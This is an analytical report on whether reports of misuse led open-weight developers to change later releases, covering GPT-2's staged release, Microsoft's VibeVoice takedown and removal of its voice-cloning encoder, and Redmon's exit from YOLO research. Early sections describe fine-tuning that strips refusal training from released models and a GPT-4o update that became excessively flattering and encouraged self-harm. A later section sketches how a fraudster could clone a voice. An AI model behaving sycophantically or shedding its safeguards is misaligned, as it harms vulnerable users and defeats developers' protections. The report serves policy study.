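# Has Observed Misuse Changed What Open-Weight Developers Release Next?

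## What it would mean for misuse to change a release decision

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open-weight language models. These releases usually leave out the training data and training code, which is why many writers prefer "open-weight" to "open-source". Other developers, including Anthropic, keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface (API).

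Some people use open-weight models to do harm. A developer cannot take back a model once it is published, but it can release the next one differently. Judging whether reports of misuse caused such a change takes care, because a company may change a release for many reasons and need not explain any of them.

### What publishing weights involves

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, listed three consequences of publishing weights. Outsiders can adapt the model to purposes its developer never planned. The developer can no longer withdraw access or moderate use. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model locally, which protects confidential data but also hides abuse.

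A developer can therefore open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside evaluators found that an April update had made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Removing a model from hosting platforms does not affect the copies people already have, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a significant barrier to many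 casual abusers.

Nor do a model's safeguards reliably survive its release. Some developers ship filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out, and anyone running the model can leave them switched off. Most also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can undo that refusal training. It takes a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes, according to the UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025). Casper and colleagues put the best resistance that any method has shown against outside attackers at several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is a small amount of computing. The abusers need not do this work themselves, since one capable team can strip a model and upload the result for everybody else. In the weeks after OpenAI published gpt-oss, hundreds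 of such altered versions appeared, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer sees little of how people use it because there are no accounts to inspect. By contrast, Anthropic, which hosts its Claude models, banned accounts that had misused them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Some publishers of open-weight models ask for contact details and agreement to an acceptable use policy before a download, but *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on sexual-abuse imagery, points out that these forms record only who obtained the model and cannot control what that person does with it. Tse and colleagues suggest measures such as looking for abuse on similar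 models that the company hosts itself, checking the altered versions that people post publicly, and sharing incident reports across the industry. Otherwise, the developer depends on security firms, researchers, police, charities and journalists to report misuse.

### What the developer still controls

Until the next model's weights go out, every decision about it remains open, and several of those decisions can carry a response to misuse.

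The developer can change the timing of the release. In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps, usually from smaller to larger versions, pausing between steps to study the effects. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The steps can also expand access to a model instead of increasing its size. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 first, then broadened access and opened an API, and published the weights last. The right length for the intervals is unsettled. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

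Size is a separate consideration because it affects both who can run a model and what the model can do. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, needs at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, while the smallest versions of DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. Holding back the large version of a model keeps its strongest capabilities out of circulation but does not prevent abuse for which the small version is good enough.

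A developer may also publish weights while withholding other components, such as the training data, the training code or one working part of a larger system. But a missing component is poor evidence of motive. Solaiman notes that developers withhold parts that would help others replicate a model because of concerns about competition and intellectual property as well as misuse.

Changing the training data probably does the most to alter what a stranger can extract from the weights, because an abuser cannot unlock what the model never learned. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering harmful material out of the data could make a model more than ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as favourable for removing a whole field of technical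 knowledge, but unfavourable for removing simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information, for instance by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt. Adding more refusal training is easier, but it mostly deters people who would not bother to remove it.

A developer can also quickly rewrite the licence's list of forbidden uses, even after the model has finished training, but the NTIA says that such restrictions can be hard to enforce. The most drastic option is to withhold the weights and offer the next model only as a hosted service.

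A report of misuse that arrives after the next model has finished training comes too late to affect its training data, but the developer can still change its licence or release date. If the developer quickly changes the terms but not the model, the reason may be timing more than indifference, and the model after that one is a better test of its response.

### From misuse to a different release

For misuse to change a release, five things have to happen in order. Someone misuses a published model. Someone else notices and identifies the model. The developer learns of the misuse. The developer takes it into account in a decision. The next release then differs from what it would otherwise have been.

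Any of these links can fail. Identifying the model is often hard, because people who run a model on their own machines can remove any watermark from its text or images, and because the abused copy may be a variant of a variant whose makers have no contact with the original developer. News of the misuse may reach a company's support desk and go no further. Or the company may consider the misuse carefully and decide to change nothing, which looks the same to outsiders as never having heard about it.

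Tse and colleagues recommend that developers monitor released models to guide the next generation, so a developer has at least endorsed the principle. They also call the methods for doing this underdeveloped. Two years earlier, the NTIA had raised a related concern that evidence strong enough to justify restricting weights might appear only after someone had already built or released a model with the dangerous capability.

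### Grades of link and the checks behind them

This report uses three grades for how firmly the public record ties a release decision to misuse. A *stated link* means the developer named observed misuse, or a finding that there was none, as a reason for a later decision. An *inferred link* means the timing and content of a change fit an earlier report of misuse, but the developer did not give the misuse as a reason. *No visible link* means someone reported misuse, but nothing in the public record shows that it affected a later release.

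Misuse here means harmful or forbidden use of a released model that someone saw and reported. Harm that a developer predicts, or produces in its own laboratory, does not count. Five checks decide the grade and how much weight it can bear:

1. Did the change come after the report? If the developer had already announced it, the report cannot have caused it.
2. Does the developer give the misuse as a reason? The answer separates a stated link from an inferred one.
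3. Does the change address that misuse? A new clause about trademarks is no answer to fraud.
4. Did it last? A safeguard that vanishes one version later was a change in one release, not in how the company releases models.
5. Would commerce, law, politics or pre-release tests have produced the change anyway?

The last check is the hardest to settle because developers usually do have other reasons to change a release. The reason may be commercial. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judge it uncertain whether Chinese developers can turn the popularity of their open models into lasting income, and a company that stops publishing weights may have found that giving them away does not pay. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers for safeguards before release and clear warnings to those who build on the model, so a developer might add either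 one to comply. A government may also press for the change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force a more closed system, although the open releases kept coming. Finally, a developer may act on its own tests without waiting for abuse, as under the policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026, which TechNode describes in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

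An invented case shows how the checks work together. Suppose a company publishes a small text model in January. In April a security firm reports that a fraud ring has fine-tuned it to write invoices in the names of real suppliers. In September the company releases a larger model only through its own API, and two months later it publishes the weights. In the accompanying notes, the company explains that after the invoice fraud it wanted time to send samples to email providers so they could improve their filters. The new licence also forbids competitors from training their own models on the output.

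The delay counts as a stated link because it came after the report, the company gives the fraud as its reason, and better filters at the email providers are a plausible remedy. The clause about competitors also came after the report, but it has nothing to do with fake invoices, so it counts as no visible link. Each change in a release therefore gets its own grade.

If the notes did not mention fraud, the link between the fraud and the delay would be inferred from the delay's date and how well it fits the misuse. That inference would be much weaker if the company began charging for its API in August, because two months without a free alternative would have been worth money whatever the fraud ring did. The same fact would cast some doubt on the link even if the notes did mention fraud. Companies prefer reasons that make them look responsible, so a stated link establishes what the developer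 said, which is good evidence about its motives but not proof. If a third model appeared the following spring with its weights available on the first day, the link to the second release would still hold, and the fourth check would record that the company had gone back to its old practice.

Finding little misuse can also lead a developer to loosen its releases. A company that publishes a small version, looks for abuse and finds little may publish the larger one sooner, or drop a precautionary restriction. This counts as a stated link if the company gives the quiet period as its reason. The evidence is weaker than a documented case of misuse, because an absence of reports may mean only that nobody was in a position to see any. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn against taking the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

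Much of the evidence that would settle these questions is private. No common standard obliges developers to explain why they published one model and not another. If a company shelved a planned model after reading about misuse of the last one, outsiders would know only if someone there mentioned it. Casper and colleagues complain that the documents describing a model often omit how much training data the developer filtered out, so a company could respond to a report of abuse by changing its filtering, where a response matters most, and leave outsiders nothing to compare. "No visible link" therefore describes only the public record, and the misuse may still have had an effect.

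## GPT-2: releasing in stages while watching for misuse

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages during 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, while watching for misuse. It had announced in advance that misuse could change the plan, but it found almost none and released every version. The case's value as evidence therefore depends on how much misuse OpenAI could detect and what it would have done had it found more.

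### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million), and withheld the larger weights, the training code and the dataset. The decision rested on predicted misuse, since nobody outside OpenAI had yet had the chance to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI called it an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

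OpenAI also had other motives, according to staff interviews in Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. One senior member remembered sitting in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled by how good the model had become. He also described withholding the model as partly "a symbolic thing", a way to start changing how the field publishes before models became dangerous enough to require it. He had also noticed that Google researchers were about to talk publicly about generating long, realistic articles, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject first.

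In May OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version and described its approach as staged release for the first time. It judged this version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already train something like it. The factors it had weighed included evidence of actual use, experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe, ease of use, the likelihood that others would replicate the model, and demand from people with good purposes for it. OpenAI hoped that further research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish the larger versions, so its plan already favoured release.

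OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, along with the report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that minimal evidence of misuse, beneficial uses and the work with partners had given OpenAI the confidence to publish. OpenAI planned to release the largest version in a few months, but warned that "findings from a partner, or malicious usage of our 774M model, could change this". Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's monitoring of websites and forums also helped inform its decisions about the staged release.

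In November OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter version. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and said it had kept to its original plan so that other developers would have a complete staged release to study.

### What OpenAI could and could not see

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They also talked to security specialists and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier had few skills and little money, and acted from ideology or curiosity. The middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The top tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term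 aims, such as state-sponsored groups.

OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 on online forums but found no direct misuse. It attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement. The people involved understood little about machine learning and showed no sign of having the means to misuse the model. A few announced plans to do so, but nobody appeared to be sharing malicious code or misusing it on a large scale.

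The middle tier was more concerning. Developers had built bots that let people use GPT-2 through Reddit and the chat service Discord, and malicious groups also organise on such sites. OpenAI thought abusers would take a long time to turn these bots into a working operation and judged the immediate risk minimal.

OpenAI admitted that it could see much less of the top tier, groups working on the scale of a state. It said these groups were hard to monitor and that it could not devote significant resources to fighting them. It thought governments and specialist companies were better equipped to do so, and its own contribution was to support outside research. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models but gave no details.

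OpenAI kept its exact method of monitoring for misuse secret, because abusers who learned which sites it watched would go elsewhere. This was a sensible precaution, and researchers who study extremists face the same difficulty, but it prevents outsiders from checking how many forums OpenAI read, in which languages or how often. Shevlane describes the staged release as a feedback loop, in which what the laboratory sees of one version informs how it shares the next, and notes that it relied more on OpenAI's own monitoring than on other researchers. Many of those researchers thought they were well placed to study the risks, and objected to OpenAI limiting access to the full model to stop it spreading.

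### What the partners tested

OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, under agreements that barred commercial use. Its standard agreement required a progress update every four weeks and a safety review of any paper 30 days before submission. Researchers at the University of Oregon examined bias, and those at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning. Researchers at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how people might use the model to deceive or radicalise others.

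Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the opening sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, and nobody selected the best stories. For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, read one story each. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4, and Kreps and McCain converted the total into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

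The 355-million-parameter version had an average credibility score of 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 1.5-billion version 6.91. The 355-million version scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant. OpenAI said the scores made it "more inclined" to release the largest version, since its output was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version, which was already public.

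The scores only partly support that reading. Kreps and McCain expected the last difference to become significant with more respondents. The largest version also earned more perfect ratings, 19 against 14, although a gap that small could easily be chance. A propagandist who can discard the bad stories will care more about the best ones than about the average. The study also used only one news event, and the comparison covers only the last step in the sequence of releases. The bigger jump in credibility came between 355 and 774 million parameters, and OpenAI had released the 774 million version in August, before Kreps and McCain reported these scores in October. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, a series of small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking risky.

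In an earlier Cornell experiment, however, a person had chosen the more convincing stories, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said in August that results like these made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models, although it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

The Middlebury researchers Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie studied whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own ideologies. They collected manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works and anarchist writings, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. They gave every copy the same opening words, about the greatest danger facing the world, then used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt until they had four linked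 passages. They made about fifty such texts with each copy.

The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly expressed the intended ideology. However, the white supremacist copy produced several lines against Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training set had repeated such arguments to rebut them. The researchers also ran a small sample of the texts through a detector built for Grover, a news-writing model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The detector's accuracy fell steeply on the fine-tuned texts, but it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers therefore thought that if it flagged even one or two per cent of a single network's posts, experts would have reasonable suspicion.

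This was a test by researchers, not observed misuse. OpenAI concluded from it that extremist groups could use GPT-2 for propaganda, but did not say how much weight it gave the finding as a reason not to release the last version.

OpenAI's own detector, built by further training an existing language model called RoBERTa, recognised about 95% of the text from the largest version. In August OpenAI had said that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. For example, suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so more than four in five flags are false. At 99.9% accuracy, it flags 9,990 posts correctly and 990 falsely.

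OpenAI agreed that 95% was too low for a detector to work alone, and said platforms would have to combine detection with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how many accounts share an internet address. It published the detector to help research, but acknowledged that abusers could use it to practise evading detection.

OpenAI said that the scarcity of misuse, the small gain in credibility from the last step and the ability of others to build similar models favoured release. It said that the persuasiveness of the hand-picked articles favoured caution, but it still released the August version. It described the extremist fine-tuning and the shortcomings of detection as problems without saying whether either had nearly delayed a release.

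### How much "no strong evidence" can prove

An invented example gives a sense of how little a quiet period may mean. Suppose five covert campaigns were using GPT-2, and OpenAI had a 10% chance of noticing each. The chance of missing any one campaign is 0.9. If the chances are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

OpenAI would therefore find no evidence of misuse 59% of the time, with five campaigns under way.

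Suppose that no campaigns and five campaigns seemed equally likely before OpenAI looked. It would always find nothing if there were none, and it would find nothing 59% of the time if there were five and it had a 10% chance of noticing each. Finding nothing would therefore lower the probability of five campaigns from 50% to 0.59 / (1 + 0.59), or about 37%, so the search provides only a little information. If OpenAI had a 50% chance of noticing each campaign, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the probability to about 3%.

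The assumption of independence makes monitoring look better than it probably was, because a method that relies on public forums misses every campaign that avoids them. Suppose there is an even chance that OpenAI's method catches nothing and an even chance that it catches each campaign 20% of the time. The average detection rate is still 10%, but the chance of missing all five campaigns rises to 66%.

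Nobody knows the real chances of detection, and they surely differed between the tiers. The chance may have been good for amateurs who announced their plans on a forum and close to zero for a state. So the monitoring gave OpenAI real evidence about the people least able to do harm and very little about the most capable. OpenAI acknowledged in November that it could not be aware of every threat. Its report also became more careful. In August, Solaiman and colleagues concluded that they had seen "minimal potential for misuse". The November edition changed this to "minimal evidence of planned misuse", which the monitoring could support.

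### The dispute over the staged release

From the start, critics called OpenAI's claims about the danger overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Fortune (2025). Many academics thought GPT-2 was nothing special, mainly a larger version of a model that OpenAI had published months earlier. Shevlane quotes one researcher who joked on Twitter that an improvement of 0.8 on a standard benchmark had apparently made the model dangerous. OpenAI responded that it was running an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

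Others defended the decision. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that AI research could only progress sustainably if researchers considered how people would misuse the models they released. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed with the critics that the algorithm contained no real leap but thought they were missing the point. He wrote that demonstrating that something is possible is often the most important step, and that laypeople were astonished. He was sure that someone would use the model maliciously, but he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

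The critics look closer to right about GPT-2 itself. The monitoring found no working misuse, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that text generators would become more attractive to abusers once their output was more reliable and coherent. But the argument for rehearsing caution early does not depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. Five years later, Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI staff involved, compared the decision to trading in a market, where a person can have the right idea about the future and still be unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Fortune reported in 2025 that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, had accused the company of rewriting the history of the release.

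Critics also doubted that withholding one model could achieve much when others could build their own. Howard estimated that renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000. Howard expected the delay to give everyone a couple of months to prepare, which he thought worthwhile, but he worried that a foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay for its own model while small groups trying to defend against such interference could not.

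OpenAI had anticipated the objection in February, when it said that its strategy would initially limit how many organisations could publish a similar model and give the field time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It was encouraged that none had published a full-size version, and that the company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover had adopted a similar staged approach. But that same month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen announced a replication, telling readers in the title that they could do the same, and by November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2.

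The main objection is that OpenAI was carrying out a nine-month plan and the monitoring changed nothing. The releases came about three months apart, and in November OpenAI referred to its "original" plan. It also wanted to give other developers a full test case, which was a reason to complete the release regardless of the monitoring results.

OpenAI's February post contained no schedule, and Shevlane writes that the partial release looked permanent at first. OpenAI introduced the stages only in May, and in August it still said that findings could change the final release. But if there were no findings of serious misuse, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have changed its plan in response to them.

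### Could misuse have stopped the last version?

A crude, public case of misuse might have delayed the next release. If OpenAI had found spammers selling a tool built on the 774-million-parameter version, that would have met its stated condition, and publishing a more capable model the next week would have been embarrassing. But OpenAI had not said how much misuse, or what kind, would be enough, and it had named no outsider to judge whether the condition was met, so it could have decided that the case was too small to count.

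OpenAI would also have had a good argument for releasing the largest version anyway. The spammers would have kept the model they already had, and judging by the Cornell scores, the largest version would have helped them only slightly more. A delay could have given email and social media companies some time to improve their defences, but that benefit would have shrunk as other large models appeared.

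Misuse by a state would have been a stronger reason to stop the release, but OpenAI was unlikely to see it. Withholding the weights would not have done much to prevent it, because a state could afford to train its own model. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers of actors.

The scarcity of observed misuse still counts as a stated link, since OpenAI gave it as a reason for both the August and November releases. The timing fits, because OpenAI had been monitoring for six months before the August release. It is much harder to say that the finding caused either release. Similar models were spreading, legitimate users wanted access, and OpenAI wanted to complete the experiment, so it might well have published on the same dates without monitoring for misuse.

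The partner studies had a better chance of changing the outcome because their results arrived before the final decision and OpenAI had promised to consider them. If Kreps and McCain had found the 1.5-billion version far more convincing than its predecessor, OpenAI's November reasoning would have counted against release. Developers can get that kind of evidence by testing a model before its release, without catching anyone misusing the last one. OpenAI also relied on judgements made before release when it later offered GPT-3 only through an API and tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights.

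## Models withdrawn after misuse and what their makers released next

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, so that case doesn't show how it would have responded to more. Microsoft found misuse of a speech model it published in August 2025. Within eleven days it took down the code and the larger version of the model, and its next speech generator left out the feature for copying a person's voice. Joseph Redmon and the creator of the face-swapping program Roop, both independent developers, have also cited harm as a reason to stop work. Neither released a safer version, so their cases concern whether to publish at all.

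### VibeVoice: ten days from release to takedown

VibeVoice, a text-to-speech system from Microsoft Research, turns a written script into a podcast-like conversation of up to 90 minutes, with up to four distinct voices, in English or Chinese. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025, according to the release notes in the project's GitHub repository (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). VibeVoice-1.5B uses a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and VibeVoice-Large uses one with 7 billion. Both came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the files.

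On 4 September Microsoft deleted the larger model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and deleted the whole GitHub repository. An outside developer recorded both deletions in the notes to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup on the public index of Python software. The next day Microsoft restored the repository without the code. It said it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had therefore disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

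A copy of the repository from December 2025 still has that wording. Sometime after 9 December, Microsoft rewrote the end of the notice but kept the September date. In the new version, Microsoft makes the same complaint about use and then says only that it has removed the text-to-speech code.

The first notice implied that Microsoft might restore the code once it met a condition, but no developer could have met that condition for a model that people had already downloaded. Microsoft may have dropped the condition because it gave up on restoring the code, or simply because the repository held a new model by December and a notice calling it disabled was no longer accurate.

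Microsoft's September notice mentions "instances" of use outside the stated intent, which could be a handful. Microsoft used stronger language in *VibeVoice-TTS*, its document on the withdrawn model, where it replaced the installation instructions with a single line, "Disabled due to widespread misuse."

### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Microsoft has not said what the misuse was, how many cases it found, who found them or whether anyone was hurt. Its original list of forbidden uses is too broad to narrow the possibilities much. The list survives in *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, a community copy of the larger model on Hugging Face. It rules out cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, passing off generated audio as genuine, and live voice conversion on phone or video calls. It also rules out background music and any language other than English or Chinese, so even making a French audiobook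 would have been out of scope.

Microsoft probably did not delete a model over French audiobooks. The change it made to its next speech generator suggests that impersonation was the problem. But this infers the misuse from the remedy, so the third of the five checks, whether the change addresses the misuse, is inconclusive here.

How Microsoft learned of the misuse is also unclear. In the documentation for the original models, it promised to log requests in scrambled form, look for patterns of abuse and publish statistics every quarter. Such logs would normally cover only hosted copies, such as the model's online demonstration, but could have revealed some abuse there. The models also add a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to their audio, so someone who received a fake might have traced it back to VibeVoice. Microsoft has not confirmed either route.

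### How the next model restricted voice cloning

VibeVoice works with heavily compressed sound. Its encoder takes a recording made at 24,000 samples a second and turns every 3,200 samples into one embedding, a list of numbers that represents the structure of that slice of sound. This gives 7.5 embeddings a second, or 150 for a twenty-second recording.

To clone a voice, the user supplies a short recording and a script. An encoder converts the recording into embeddings, which the language model processes with the script. The model then continues in the same voice, much as a text model continues a story in the style of its opening. A smaller component produces an embedding for each new slice of speech, and a decoder turns these into sound. The model needs no further training on the person's voice. In the instructions for the Hugging Face copy, cloning a voice differs from generating ordinary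 speech only by one extra entry that points to an audio file.

Microsoft released its next speech generator, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B, on 3 December 2025. It uses a language model with half a billion parameters, speaks in one voice at a time and produces its first sound about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. Users can choose only from voices that Microsoft has already processed. Microsoft said in its announcement that it supplied the voices in this form "to mitigate deepfake risks" and to keep the initial delay short. It told anyone who needed a custom voice to contact the team.

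Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, the model's documentation, is more explicit. The first measure it lists against misuse is removing the "acoustic tokenizer", to stop users from creating their own embeddings. The tokenizer consists of an encoder and a decoder, and Microsoft must have kept the decoder, because the model could not produce sound without it. The documentation gives the decoder's size, about 340 million parameters, but no longer gives the encoder's.

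A fraudster with a 20-second clip of a company's finance director speaking at a conference could give VibeVoice-1.5B the clip and a script about an urgent payment, and get the script read in the director's voice. The Realtime model alone gives him no way to turn the clip into embeddings, so he would have to use one of Microsoft's voices, which would not fool anyone who knows the director.

Leaving out the encoder is a sturdier safeguard than refusal training, because the model contains no disabled function to switch back on. But Microsoft describes the older models' tokenizer in almost the same terms as the new one's, and if the trained components are also the same, the encoder in VibeVoice-1.5B could be used with the new model. A skilled attacker might also reconstruct an encoder from the decoder. Fraudsters don't need to do either while the older models, which can already clone voices,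 are available.

The deepfake risk explains why Microsoft did not publish the encoder. Speed explains only why it included prepared voices, which save work when the user asks for speech. The developers of CrispASR, separate software that can run the model, describe these voices as pre-computed caches, meaning that the language model has already processed each sample. Microsoft could have published the encoder as well, for users willing to wait a little longer.

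Other features of the Realtime model had nothing to do with the misuse. The August documentation, preserved in the PyPI backup, already listed a half-billion-parameter streaming version as forthcoming, so Microsoft had planned the small size and fast response before anyone misused the first models. Microsoft also dropped a second encoder, which captured the content of a recording rather than its sound, and presented this as part of the streaming design.

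Microsoft linked its takedown of the code and the larger model to misuse. The link between misuse and the missing encoder is inferred, though the inference is strong. Microsoft justified the omission by the risk of deepfakes, which any speech developer might cite, and did not refer to what it had found in September. But it made the change three months later, in the same family of models, and explained it on the same page as the notice about misuse. The new documentation also forbids users to circumvent the safeguards, a clause that was missing from the original list and is consistent with a concern about misuse.

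The change also lasted beyond the first day. On 16 December Microsoft added experimental voices in nine languages and 11 English styles, again ready-made. In January 2026 it released VibeVoice-ASR with weights and instructions for fine-tuning, but that model is a speech recogniser, which transcribes recordings and cannot imitate anyone. It does need to encode recordings, and Microsoft does not say whether its encoder would work with the speech generator.

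### The copies that stayed in circulation

Microsoft never completely withdrew the smaller original model. In August 2026, almost a year after the company removed the code for running the model, the weights were still available on its Hugging Face page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*. Microsoft had edited the page's description early that year, so it had not simply forgotten the page. It had called the larger version considerably more stable, at least for Chinese speech. That may be why it removed only the larger version, but it has not given a reason.

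Outsiders restored the rest almost immediately. When the repository disappeared, the developer of the PyPI backup had a copy of the code that was about two days old. The developer also re-uploaded the models and, on 6 September, promised unofficial fine-tuning code. Another developer later adapted the larger model to Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software for running AI models. The Hugging Face page for that version now has instructions for cloning a voice and training the model further, and still includes Microsoft's list of forbidden uses.

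Microsoft had little legal power to stop others from sharing copies, because the MIT licence permits redistribution. The takedown may have put off people who would only have followed the official instructions, but anyone who searched for the model by name could still have found a working copy. Microsoft's own page still had the smaller version.

### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

Redmon created YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", which finds and labels objects in images in real time. He presented the first version in 2016 and published the third in 2018, while a graduate student at the University of Washington. By then he was uneasy about it. The third paper, quoted by Clark (2018) in *Import AI 88*, jokes that the technology is in good hands at Google and Facebook, which would never use it to harvest personal information, and that military funders have never killed anyone with a new invention.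 After the military took an interest in computer vision for drones, Redmon (2018) questioned the ethics of research that reinforces harmful structures of power in a public talk, *Computers can see. Now what?*

Redmon announced in February 2020 that he had left computer vision (CV) research. He did so during a Twitter argument about a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that authors must discuss the broader impact of their papers. Roger Grosse, a professor at the University of Toronto, had asked for an example of a paper that somebody should decide not to submit on those grounds, and Redmon gave himself as an example. "I stopped doing CV research because I saw the impact my work was having," he wrote, in a tweet quoted in *Code No Evil*. He said that he had loved the work, but that the military applications and privacy concerns had become impossible to ignore.

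Several people in the exchange thought Redmon had drawn the wrong conclusion, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). Kevin Zakka, a Stanford student, suggested he could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness. Others proposed that he limit himself to something like medical imaging. Grosse argued that predicting the effects of research takes expertise that authors lack, so specialists should do it. Redmon called it a really bad argument that researchers need not think about the effects because it is hard and others can do it.

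Redmon said he stopped publishing because of harmful uses of his work, but he named only two kinds of use and no particular incident. Military use of an object detector may also be legal and allowed by its licence, so it counts as misuse only if one accepts his judgement that it was harmful. The change in his behaviour still supports his account. He had the same worries in 2018 but published anyway, and by 2020 he said he had seen the effects. He had also moved to a laboratory that studies programming languages, so a change of interests may have contributed to his decision.

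Redmon's departure from computer vision had little effect on the technology. By June 2020 three other developers, Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao, were working on version four of YOLO (El Bruno, 2020). Redmon's website, *Joseph Chet Redmon*, lists no papers between YOLOv3 and 2026. He has since returned to computer vision at the research institute Ai2, where he works on OlmoEarth, a project that analyses observations of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. This work seems to roughly follow the advice he received in 2020 to choose a field where the harm was easier to live with.

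### Face-swapping tools

Roop is a free program that uses a single photograph to replace a face in a video. Its author stopped developing it after an incident in the summer of 2023. While he was taking a break, a developer with permission to edit the project added what the author called a "problematic video" to its documentation, and nobody told him for two weeks. In the notice closing the project, preserved in a copy of Roop, he called this a complete breach of trust and said he had neither the interest nor the time to oversee software "with such ethical issues".

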